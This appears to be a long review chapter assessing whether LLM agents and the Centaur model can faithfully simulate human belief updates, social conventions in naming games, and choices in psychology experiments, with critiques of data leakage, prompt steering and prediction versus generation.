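In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied the step that opinion simulations repeat most often, in which an agent reads messages and revises its view. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six LLMs then simulated each participant, using that person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, and answers about demographics and personality.

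For five of the six models, the average opinion after reading did not differ significantly from the human average. The errors for individuals were larger, at 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. GPT-5-Mini had the second-largest individual error but the most accurate average, 0.01 points off, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

The agents also changed their minds more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and most models gave too many neutral answers. If two people in ten move by two points, four agents in ten move by one point, and the rest of each group stays put, the average size of the change is 0.4 points in both groups. A platform that used the agents to predict whether a few users will change sides would still get the wrong answer.

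The models' rankings of the comments were unrelated to people's, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 means identical rankings. People disagreed a good deal about which comments were convincing, and that would limit any model's accuracy. The LLMs, however, tended to prefer the same comments whichever person they were playing. These results are some evidence that LLMs and people respond to different features of an argument, although Pohl and colleagues did not test whether the comments a model ranked highest were the ones that persuaded it.

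The prompt had to include each person's starting opinion. When the models guessed it instead from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the opinions wrong both before and after reading. Removing demographics and personality from the prompt had no consistent effect, and those details hardly predicted how people changed their minds either.

Many simulations start agents with random opinions and run for several rounds. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round begins from the slightly wrong opinions that the previous round produced. Their experiment covered only one round, so they did not measure how fast the error grows. If agents take small steps towards neutral more often than people do, they could reach a consensus that a human group would not, but the errors might also cancel out.

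### Why predicting each choice is a different test

People's individual choices are hard to predict. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2026) tested LLMs on 31,865 real online shopping sessions. Prompted LLMs produced the shopper's actual next action 11.86% of the time, and a small model trained further on real sessions did so 17.26% of the time.

Low accuracy of this kind does not by itself count against a model's decision rule. If a shopper chooses at random between two pages, a model with the right rule will still predict the wrong page half the time. No model could do better than that in population B from the conformity example when half of the others conform. A model with the right rule should reproduce the probability of each choice and how that probability changes with the situation.

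### Models that simplify individuals on purpose

Defenders of LLM simulations can answer that every model of society simplifies the people in it. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposes that researchers use LLMs as economists use *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They would give a simulated person money, information and preferences, and see what it does. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) points out that economists still rely on perfectly optimizing agents despite plenty of evidence that people don't optimize perfectly. Physicists likewise treat gas molecules as points without volume, which works well at low pressure but fails in a dense gas, where the volume of the molecules matters.

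The reply holds when the group-level result does not depend on the features the model gets wrong. Experimental markets are a promising case. When traders expect a higher price, they push the price up in a positive-feedback market and down in a negative-feedback market. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) reports that LLM traders reproduced the human difference in trend-following between the two kinds of market, although in negative-feedback markets they were less naive and more obstinate than people. The feedback may largely determine the group-level result, so that traders with different habits produce similar results.

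In other cases the simplified feature is part of the mechanism. In an example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person has each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2, the riot would stop at one person. If everyone had the average threshold, nobody would start. A simulation whose agents differ as little as those on the lattice could miss such a riot even if their average threshold were exactly right.

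In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue real meetings and debates for 30 turns. The simulated speakers interrupted, misunderstood and contradicted one another far less than people did. When the prompt told the models to include such behaviour as often as people do, they included it more often than people. Unusually smooth conversation may not matter in a study of which facts reach a committee, but it does in a study of how committees recover from misunderstandings.

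A good idealization also keeps the cause the researcher is studying. The proportional givers in the public goods game are far simpler than any LLM, yet they reproduce the decline in contributions because they respond to what others gave. Experiments on individuals had already shown that many people do the same. Most of the LLMs did not respond to others' contributions in a humanlike way.

One way to check the reply is to change the individuals and see whether the group result stays the same. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' nine models provide such a check, and the level of cooperation varied widely between them under the same payoffs on the same lattice. The similarity between the two fixed networks is more likely to hold across different individuals, since people and Llama 4 agents both showed it while following different rules. Theories that expect uneven networks to promote cooperation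 usually assume that players copy their most successful neighbours. Players who do not copy success, including players who choose at random, have no such reason to cooperate more on uneven networks. The match therefore supports only the conclusion that people probably do not copy successful neighbours in the way those theories assume, and does not show what they do instead.

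## Tests of whether agents interact, obey the prompt or recall published research

A researcher needs to know whether LLM agents' behaviour came from interacting with each other before asking whether the agents and people share a mechanism. When Bin Tareaf's agents all picked the top name on the same list, they agreed without influencing each other, so there was no social mechanism to compare with a human one.

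A 2026 position paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, lists three ways agents can reproduce a human social effect. They may recall the effect because the model's training data described it. They may obey a prompt that assigns them a role from which the effect follows. Or they may produce it by interacting, with each agent responding to what the others do. These can also combine. The paper argues that close agreement with human data, even GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 with real treatment effects, cannot show which of them produced the effect.

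### Telling the sources apart

Suppose 30 agents are prompted to trust their friends and discuss a false rumour for several rounds. Most of them end up believing it, as people often do according to published studies. The result could come from the agents' interaction, the prompt or recall of published research, and the researcher can separate any two of these sources by changing one thing.

| To separate | Change | What to look for |
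|---|---|---|
| Recall and obedience | Tell the agents to distrust their friends | Obedient agents now reject the rumour, while agents that recall the published result still believe it |
| Recall and interaction | Show each agent the rumour but no messages from other agents | Agents that recall the result still believe it, while agents that were persuading each other no longer do |
| Obedience and interaction | Keep the prompt and change the size of the group or who meets whom | The outcome changes if it came from interaction and stays the same if it came from the prompt |

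Agents can interact and recall research at the same time. An agent may have read that people believe what their friends believe, and may apply this rule to the messages it receives. Taking the messages away would then remove the effect, even though the rule came from research. So it matters whether agents recall an outcome ("most people end up believing the rumour") or a rule ("people believe what their friends believe"). Either can come from data leakage, which occurs when a model's training data contains the findings that researchers later test it on.

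### Conventions in a naming game

People settle on shared words and greetings without anyone deciding for the whole group, and the naming game is a simple model of how this might happen. In the standard theoretical version, each agent keeps a list of words. One agent says a word from its list to another. If the listener already has that word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds it. After enough random meetings, everyone uses the same word. People who play similar games in the laboratory also reach shared conventions.

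In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 LLM agents play a coordination game. In each interaction, the program paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents picking at random would match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points each per interaction, so they had a strong reason to coordinate.

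The prompt described a game between two players and told the agent to maximize its own points. It listed the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the scores, but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. The program shuffled the letters for every agent each time, which prevented the kind of agreement that Bin Tareaf saw.

All four models reached group-wide conventions, three of them within 15 rounds of play by the whole population. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose among all 26 letters of the alphabet.

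Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even in models whose individual agents initially showed no preference among the ten letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias and traced it in a game with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. Agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. They still had no overall preference in the second interaction.

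The bias appeared in the third round. Agents that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M 84.8% of the time. Agents with the same record but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would have been equal if the model had treated the letters alike. Differences of this kind made M more common, which gave other agents more reason to choose it.

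The researchers also added committed agents, which always played the letter that the group had rejected. When there were enough of these agents, they overturned the convention. In human experiments the tipping point is around 25% of the group. Among the LLM groups it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups that started with a consensus on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

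### Whether the agents were recalling the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They first argued that the researchers had built convergence into their code, because after a match the program cuts an agent's list down to the matched word, which makes that word more likely to match again.

It is unclear how far this applies to the LLM agents. In their original paper, Flint Ashery and colleagues describe the deletion rule as part of the theoretical model, and say the LLM agents see a record of recent interactions that includes both matches and mismatches. But in their reply, they do not deny using the rule, and defend it as a standard part of the game.

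Repeating a successful word is not enough to bring a group to agreement. Suppose agents remember only their last interaction, keep their letter after a match and take their partner's letter after a mismatch. When an agent playing Q meets one playing M, the two swap letters, so the number of agents on each letter never changes and the group never agrees. Agreement depends on what agents choose when their records are longer and more mixed, and in this game the LLM makes those choices.

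The objection is much stronger against a later version of the game, in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). The LLM only answers yes or no when another agent proposes a word, and after a yes the program deletes all the other words from the agent's list. Under this rule, even agents that answered at random would eventually end up with a single shared word.

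Barrie and Törnberg's second objection was data leakage. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers and the researchers checked its work by hand. Most models recognized a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and said the best move after a success was to repeat it. They predicted less reliably that the game would converge, although many did. The agents might therefore be acting on what they already know about how people play such games.

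In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. Research on naming games is mostly about populations, so models drawing on it should have suspected a population. This makes it unlikely that the models were recalling what outcome such a population reaches. It is weaker evidence that they weren't recalling how an individual player should behave, since that advice is the same in a two-player game.

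They also argued that locking in early would hinder group-wide agreement. If one pair matches on F, another matches on J, and all four agents keep their letters for good, the group cannot agree. GPT-4.1 had said that rational players would lock in, so the agents cannot have been following that advice strictly. But Barrie and Törnberg asked about the best move after a success, and the agents nearly always repeated a successful letter. They changed letters after failures, which is also sensible in a coordination game.

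The reply's argument from committed minorities has a similar limit. Agents recalling a predetermined letter would have ignored the minority, so the tipping points are evidence against that kind of recall. But agents that had learned from textbooks to choose whatever their recent partners chose would also have switched to the minority's letter.

Collective bias supports the authors better, because nothing in the published research would lead Llama 3.1 agents to drop an established letter for another, or lead different models to prefer different letters. A model that had reproduced the theoretical result would have chosen each letter equally often.

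The strongest evidence came from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers and a fourth. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible record of recent interactions. They then replaced the LLM with simulated agents that chose words using these probabilities, which let them run very large groups with little compute. The results closely matched those of groups that ran the LLM itself.

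When agents chose between "White" and "African" using GPT-4o's probabilities, the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% in the smallest groups shown to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the groups grew. Each agent followed the same table of probabilities at every group size and only the pattern of interactions differed, so neither the prompt nor anything the model had memorized about coordination games can explain the change. For "her" and "his", groups using Qwen's or Phi's probabilities settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his", although all four models had nearly the same initial preference.

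The authors also conceded to their critics that in informal tests in early 2024, most LLMs said they based their choices in the ultimatum game on the existing literature. That game of offers and rejections, which Bin Tareaf also used, has a famous human result that a model could copy, whereas the naming game does not specify which letter should win.

### Conventions among LLMs and among people

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked whether LLM groups can form conventions through interaction, and the reply succeeds on that question. They state that they do not treat the agents as stand-ins for people.

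Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object that even the result about LLMs depends a good deal on the prompt. The experimenters told the agents to maximize points and rewarded them for matching, and such payoffs had already led to conventions in earlier models. In their view, the study shows that LLMs can sustain a convention when given a stake in it, but not which conventions they would form from concerns of their own. However, in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), groups of 24 GPT-4o agents agreed on a name without any explicit reward, so at least some models do not need points to coordinate.

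The evidence about people is thinner. Theoretical agents and human players had already converged in naming games, and LLM agents now do too. This makes it a little more plausible that the pairing and the incentive matter more than the players' psychology. The tipping points suggest that psychology matters more when a minority tries to overturn a convention. The critical minority can be 2% in one model and 67% in another, so it depends heavily on how individuals weigh their past interactions. Nobody could have worked out the human figure of about 25% from the LLM results.

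Collective bias could still suggest an experiment with people. Researchers could choose two names that individuals like equally, have many groups play the game, and see whether one name wins more often. Flint Ashery and colleagues call for human tests of this kind. Researchers could also record what people choose after two failures and compare the results with the 84.8% and 45.1% for Llama 3.1.

People can recall research too. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that in coordination games, economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes theory predicts. An experimenter can avoid this by recruiting people who have never studied economics, but every widely used LLM was trained on text about it.

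### An audit of published simulations

In the January 2026 version of their audit, Zhou and colleagues examined 42 studies that simulate social behaviour with LLM agents, and could assess 34 of them. They checked six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR:

- Profile: agents have distinct backgrounds or personalities.
- Interaction: agents respond to each other, not to a summary written by the researcher.
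- Memory: agents retain what has happened to them.
- Minimal control: the prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: agents cannot work out what the experiment is testing.
- Realism: the researchers compare any claim about people with human data.

Zhou and colleagues report that 90.7% of the studies violated at least one of six requirements. Only three of the 34 assessed studies met all six, so the rate should be 31 out of 34, or 91.2%. The reported figure doesn't fit all 42 studies in the audit either, since 38 out of 42 is 90.5%, though it would match 39 out of 43. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, but the sample is small, and two more compliant studies would have lowered the rate to about 85%.

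To test whether LLMs were unaware of what an experiment was about, Zhou and colleagues gave five models the studies' instructions and asked them. On average, the models recognized the experiment in 47.6% of cases. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 did best, each recognizing 18 of the 34 studies (52.9%). The LLMs often outperformed human annotators at recognizing classic experiments.

The same five LLMs classified 65.3% of the instructions as steering agents excessively. This is probably too high, because the LLMs often counted a personality trait in a persona prompt as steering, while the human annotators saw it as a reasonable way to vary a population.

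Recognition and steering matter only if they change what agents do, so Zhou and colleagues reran five published experiments under stricter conditions.

| Experiment | Original design | Stricter design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news | The prompt told agents to show confirmation bias | No such instruction | The share of believers fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents were all alike and saw everyone's relationships | Agents had personalities and inferred relationships from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
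| Telephone game | The prompt asked agents to pass a message on accurately | No such request | The message drifted from the original faster |
| Herd effect | The prompt stated how many peers chose each answer | Agents discussed the question with peers | Agents switched to the peers' answer less often, and in some settings the effect disappeared |
| Network growth | Newcomers saw how many friends each user had | Newcomers talked to each user before choosing friends | The distribution of friends came closer to Twitter's |

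The false-news rerun is the clearest case of agents obeying the prompt, because the researchers changed only the sentence about confirmation bias. Without it, agents often said they wanted independent verification before believing a claim. When the researchers reversed it, the agents behaved much as they had without it. Slightly rewording the prompts did not change this pattern. Still, about a third of the agents believed the news without any instruction to be biased.

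The friends-and-enemies experiment is the best evidence of recall. It was based on psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that groups of three tend towards balance. Three mutual friends are balanced, and so are two friends with a common enemy. A later version also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original design, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning to justify their choices. Zhou and colleagues then introduced the changes separately. Making agents interact had almost no effect on the share of balanced groups, giving them distinct profiles reduced it by 14%, and hiding the purpose of the experiment reduced it by 26%.

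The effect may have persisted, however. Each of the three agents can like or dislike the other two, which gives 64 possible patterns. If feelings must be mutual to count as friendship or enmity, only five of the 64 patterns, or about 8%, are balanced, so a rate of 34.4% would still be well above chance. The stricter version also changed how relationships were measured, using a program to rate how positive the agents' descriptions of each other were, and this could explain some of the drop.

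The telephone game is known for the way people distort messages as they pass them on, and the agents did this more under the stricter design. The instruction to be accurate had suppressed the effect. The agents still had no reason of their own to shorten or embellish a story, so the result does not show that they distort messages for the reasons people do.

The herd-effect rerun is harder to interpret because it changed how much the agents knew. In the original, an agent read exactly how many peers had chosen each answer. In the rerun, it had to infer the majority view from five rounds of discussion. People might also follow a majority less often if they had to infer its view. The smaller effect could therefore mean that the original agents were acting out a famous experiment, or only that the rerun gave agents less clear information about the majority.

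De Marzo and colleagues had to shuffle the users' names to get a distribution like Twitter's, but Zhou and colleagues' rerun of the network simulation produced one without this step. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their design reflects authentic social behaviour. But newcomers in the original simulation chose friends by how many friends each user already had, while newcomers in the rerun chose them by personality. Since two different rules produced similar distributions, the distribution cannot show which rule people follow.

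The reruns used GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini, which are all old now. Stronger models probably recognize more experiments because they tend to recall more of the literature, but this may or may not change how they behave.

### Tests for recall and their limits

Researchers can easily ask the model what the experiment is about before they run it. But as Flint Ashery and colleagues point out, a model can recognize a game and still respond only to the prompt. They admit that this is hard to test conclusively. Asking may also cause the model to recognize the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, which invited the model to look for one, and an agent that only has to pick a letter may never do so.

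Testing whether recognising an experiment changes a model's behaviour is more informative than testing for recognition alone. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants heard others give the same plainly wrong answer, and many went along with it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) includes a version that tells the model the name of the experiment it is in. It also suggests, but does not run, a version that gives the wrong name. If a model in an Asch test were given the name of another famous experiment and behaved as people do in that one, it would be responding to the name and not to the other participants' answers.

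Researchers can change the surface details of a famous experiment to make it harder for a model to recognize. Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters used as options with random six-character strings and rewrote the prompt as a list and as a story, and their groups still reached biased agreements. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that this helps, because a model can recognize a coordination game from its payoffs whatever the options are called. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o screen their prompts and discarded any instructions from which it could guess the theory, but a stronger agent might still guess the theory from a prompt that passed. Disguising an experiment heavily can also change the experiment itself, as happened in the herd-effect rerun.

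Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model has seen. Researchers would also have to run it with people to get human results for comparison, and the game would have to capture some behaviour worth studying. Once they published the results, later models might train on them. Changing a known game's payoffs is easier. Bin Tareaf paid players for rejecting offers in the ultimatum game, so the published pattern for the ordinary game was no longer a reliable guide to how to play. Most of the models failed to adjust fully, but they might have been repeating the published pattern or just reasoning badly.

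Lone-agent baselines show what agents would do without each other. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) used 2,000 prompts without any memory to check for preferences among ten letters before running a naming game on networks. Such a baseline would have revealed that Bin Tareaf's agents were picking the top of the list, but not the bias in Llama 3.1, which appeared only in the third interaction. Flint and colleagues recorded an agent's choices after every possible history, which is more thorough but practical only when the choices are few and the memory is short. Neither method can show whether an agent learned its way of responding to others from research, from novels or from the game itself.

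Controlling the training data would deal with recall more directly. A partial form of this control compares a model before and after its developers tune it to follow instructions. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a strong collective bias in the untuned version of Llama 3.1, so tuning was not needed to produce it. Anagnou and Salge describe an Asch-style experiment in which tuning sharply reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. It reduced conformity only slightly in Mistral and Qwen 2, whose untuned versions seldom conformed. They infer that the tendency to conform came from the original training text.

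That text includes both research on conformity and ordinary accounts of people conforming, and the comparison cannot separate the two. A subtler experiment that Anagnou and Salge cite cannot separate them either. In it, models conformed more when their votes were public or would count in a performance review, and five of the six models responded to such social pressure. People do too, but psychology textbooks describe this effect, so a model could have learned the rule there.

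Barrie and Törnberg mention two methods that might detect leakage without retraining. One is to search the network for features that activate when a model recognizes something. The other is to measure how well the model predicts a prompt's wording, since text it predicts unusually well may have been in its training data. They leave open whether either method would work for simulated groups.

The most direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but with all research on herding removed for one of them. This would be expensive, and it would be difficult to filter out every textbook, news story and blog post that mentions herding. The filtered model would also still have read many stories in which people follow a crowd. If its agents herded anyway, researchers could rule out recall of published findings, but they would still have to check whether the agents herd under the same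 conditions as people.

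## Centaur and models trained on human choices

Researchers can add records of people's choices to a model's training text instead of removing research from it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the choices of 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments to create Centaur. Centaur predicts human choices better than almost all the specialist models that psychologists had written for those experiments.

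The dataset, Psych-101, mostly covers how individuals learn and decide, and its makers plan to add social psychology and economic games later. Centaur therefore offers little direct evidence about herding or polarization. But it has matched more human choices than any other simulation discussed so far, which makes it a good test of whether a model that accurately matches people's choices also shows how they make them.

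### How Centaur works

Binz and colleagues rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text. Each prompt contains the instructions followed by one participant's whole session. In one experiment, participants decide whether to plant trees in a garden and learn from the points they earn which trees grow well there. For each trial, the text lists the tree's features, the key the participant pressed and the points that followed.

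Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices. Training counted only errors on the tokens that record those choices, so Centaur learned to predict what participants did rather than how instructions are worded. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the corresponding layer of Centaur computes XW + αXL₁L₂. Training kept all of Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted only the small matrices L₁ and L₂, which added 0.15% to the number of parameters.

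The researchers scored each model by averaging −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the actual choice a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives it 80% scores 0.22.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
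| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options after training on two-option versions | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new participants were the 10% whom the researchers had left out of training. Centaur predicted their choices better than the specialist models did in all but one experiment. The specialist models are short formulas with a few adjustable parameters. A typical one keeps an estimated value for each option and moves it part of the way towards each reward, for example from 0.5 to 0.75 after a reward of 1.

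The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because only Centaur could adjust to individuals. It read each person's earlier choices, whereas the researchers fitted the cognitive models with a single set of parameters for all the training participants and applied it to the new ones. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately. Adjusting to individuals would be a large advantage with population A from the conformity example, where a person's first answer at f = 0.5 reveals all their later ones.

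The specialist models were also at a disadvantage in the new tasks. In the task with three options, they used parameters from an experiment with two options, and their score of 0.98 was not much better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing.

### Running Centaur without a human record

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur take part in experiments, adding its own choices to the prompt instead of a person's. In one of these, the two-step task, a participant picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On that planet, the participant picks an alien, who may give them treasure.

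Suppose a participant's rocket lands on the planet it does not usually go to, and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same rocket again, while someone who plans will take the other rocket, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated sessions showed a similar spread, which is better than the uniform behaviour of many LLM agents.

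In another experiment, participants watched games and predicted the players' moves. Some moves came from people and others from an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the human moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time, and people showed the same kind of gap. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must have picked up on something important for human cognition. The gap could also arise simply because a model trained on human writing and choices has had more practice at predicting people.

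Binz and colleagues make broad claims for Centaur in the published paper, but they do not claim that it shares a mechanism with people. They write that it can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, and they call it a foundation model of human cognition. They say the next step is to translate the model into a unified theory. They also suggest examining Centaur's internal workings for hypotheses about how people process information, and then testing those hypotheses on people. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Wrong* that a 2024 draft made a stronger claim, presenting Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

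### Predictions without the task

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depends on the task information in its prompts. They altered the prompts in three ways for the four tasks on which it predicted human behavior best.

| Prompt | What it contained | Centaur against the specialist models |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The record of trials only | Better on all four tasks |
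| Misleading instructions | An order always to output J, then the record of trials | Better on all four tasks |
| No context | Only the keys the participant had pressed | Better on two of the four tasks |

Centaur did better with the original text than with any of these prompts, so it used some of the information they left out. Liu and Ding still conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

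The misleading prompt is weak evidence for that conclusion. Liu and Ding expected a model to answer J every time if it understood the order. But Centaur was trained to predict a participant's next key, so if the record shows the participant pressing other keys too, a good predictor should ignore the order. The prompt without instructions is not decisive either, because the record still shows what each choice earned. In the garden task, it also gives the points the participant would have earned by choosing differently.

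The prompt that contained only key presses is more informative. Suppose a participant repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A rule based only on this gives the actual choice a probability of 80% in four out of five trials and 20% in the other, for an average score of 0.50. Lower scores are better, so the rule beats the specialist models' average of 0.56 across Psych-101, although it includes nothing about trees, rewards or planets.

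In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu similarly found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from how people's choices depend on their earlier ones. Centaur beat the specialist models even when the prompt described no task, but when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history, it underperformed on other tasks.

Centaur's developers ran a related check on two experiments, one on gambles and the other on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. They had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the earlier ones. It still matched the specialist models, but reached only about half of the estimated noise ceiling, the best score that the randomness in people's choices should allow. When it could see the earlier choices, it had scored well above that ceiling, because the estimate ignored patterns that run from one choice to the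 next. So Centaur had learned something about the choices themselves, but most of its lead in these experiments came from seeing the earlier choices.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) also counts against the idea that such models learn only shortcuts. It trained 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on parts of Psych-101. The models used different information in different tasks, which a single shortcut would not explain. Larger models were not much better at predicting familiar experiments but transferred better to new ones.

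People tend to repeat their choices, so a model that picks this up has learned a fact about human behaviour. But people can repeat a choice out of habit, from a lack of interest in the experiment, or because they believe it was a good one, and Centaur's score would be the same in each case.

### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole session

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a reversal task in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap without warning after 50 trials.

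Suppose a participant plays the first machine for 54 trials, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the second from then on. A rule that predicts each choice will be the same as the last is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same rule makes the choices itself, it never switches machines. It predicted well because each prediction started from the participant's latest choice, which already reflected what the participant had learned.

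In principle, prediction and generation go together. If rewards are fixed in advance, the probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each given the choices before it:

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_T) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A model that gave exactly the right probability after every possible record would therefore also produce sessions just as people do. If a model has a good average score but generates unhumanlike sessions, some of its probabilities must be wrong, and the average hides the errors. The errors might be in a few crucial choices, such as the switch. They might also come after records that no participant produced, which the model creates for itself once it has made an odd choice.

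Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur both ways on three tasks:

- In the reversal task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well on its own. In some runs it never left the first machine. Llama, without the training on human choices, produced a more humanlike switch.
- In the horizon task, people choose between two machines and explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as the specialist model, but its own choices did not show this effect.
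- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur's training did not include it, and the specialist model was better at both predicting and generating. Centaur too often kept to the old rule or lost track of the right one.

The comparison data for the reversal task came from a learning formula, not people, although people and animals are known to switch several trials after such a reversal.

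The horizon result seems to conflict with Centaur's own paper. Binz and colleagues ran the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8 on average) and showed a similar preference for the machine it knew less about. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine and whether this depended on the number of choices left. Both could be right if Centaur explores about as much as people do on average but does not explore more when more choices remain. Running both analyses on the same simulated sessions would show whether this is the case.

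A simulated society depends on how well a model generates behaviour, because its agents respond to what they and other agents have already done, with no human record to correct them. In the reversal task, training improved Centaur's predictions but seems to have made the behaviour it generated less human.

### Matching Centaur without its training

Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether other language models could do as well as Centaur on the two-step task without training on human choices. They gave five general-purpose models a file describing the rewards in the game, and a program looked up the relevant entry and added it to each prompt. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54 and Centaur scored 0.51 (lower is better), but the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095). The other four scored between 0.55 and 0.58, significantly worse than Centaur. All five did better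 than the specialist model, which scored 0.61.

The lack of a significant difference is limited evidence, because the test used only 300 decisions and may have been too small to detect one. Da Pelo and colleagues also had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, and they describe the comparison as approximate.

A more serious problem is that the file showed which choices would be rewarded on the current trial, which no participant could have known. When the researchers removed that information, the scores of the two models they retested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, where tossing a coin scores 0.69. The experiment therefore shows that a model can score well on this task by using information the participants didn't have, but not that an ordinary model can match Centaur when given the same information.

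Da Pelo and colleagues also rated Centaur's internal design against four requirements drawn from theories of how people learn the task. The system should update its estimates after every reward, plan using the chances that each rocket reaches each planet, hold information between the two steps, and have a limited memory. They judged that Centaur meets only the requirement to hold information, and gave it 0.17 out of 1 for structure, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance.

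Two of those judgements are open to dispute. They decided that Centaur does not plan, because it computes its answer in a single pass without an explicit table of the rockets' chances. But a network could encode those chances in its internal activity, and only examining that activity would show whether it does. They also decided that Centaur does not learn from each reward, because its parameters stay fixed during the task, but a model with fixed parameters can still respond to each reward as it appears in the prompt. The point about memory is much stronger, since Centaur can draw on a prompt of about 32,000 tokens and a person can keep only a few items in mind.

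### Brain data

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. As in the earlier work on object recognition, they tested whether weighted sums of the model's internal values could predict activity in scans not used to fit the weights. Centaur's values predicted brain activity better than Llama's did at every layer they examined, and much better than those of a conventional cognitive model. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, the correlation peaked at about 0.37.

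The researchers describe this as internal representations becoming more aligned with human neural activity. The result is notable because Centaur's training included no brain data, but it could have a simple cause. Centaur's predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hand. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that predicts button presses well should also be good at predicting activity in the area that moves the finger. Centaur also did better than Llama in areas linked to reward, but the record it was given included rewards.

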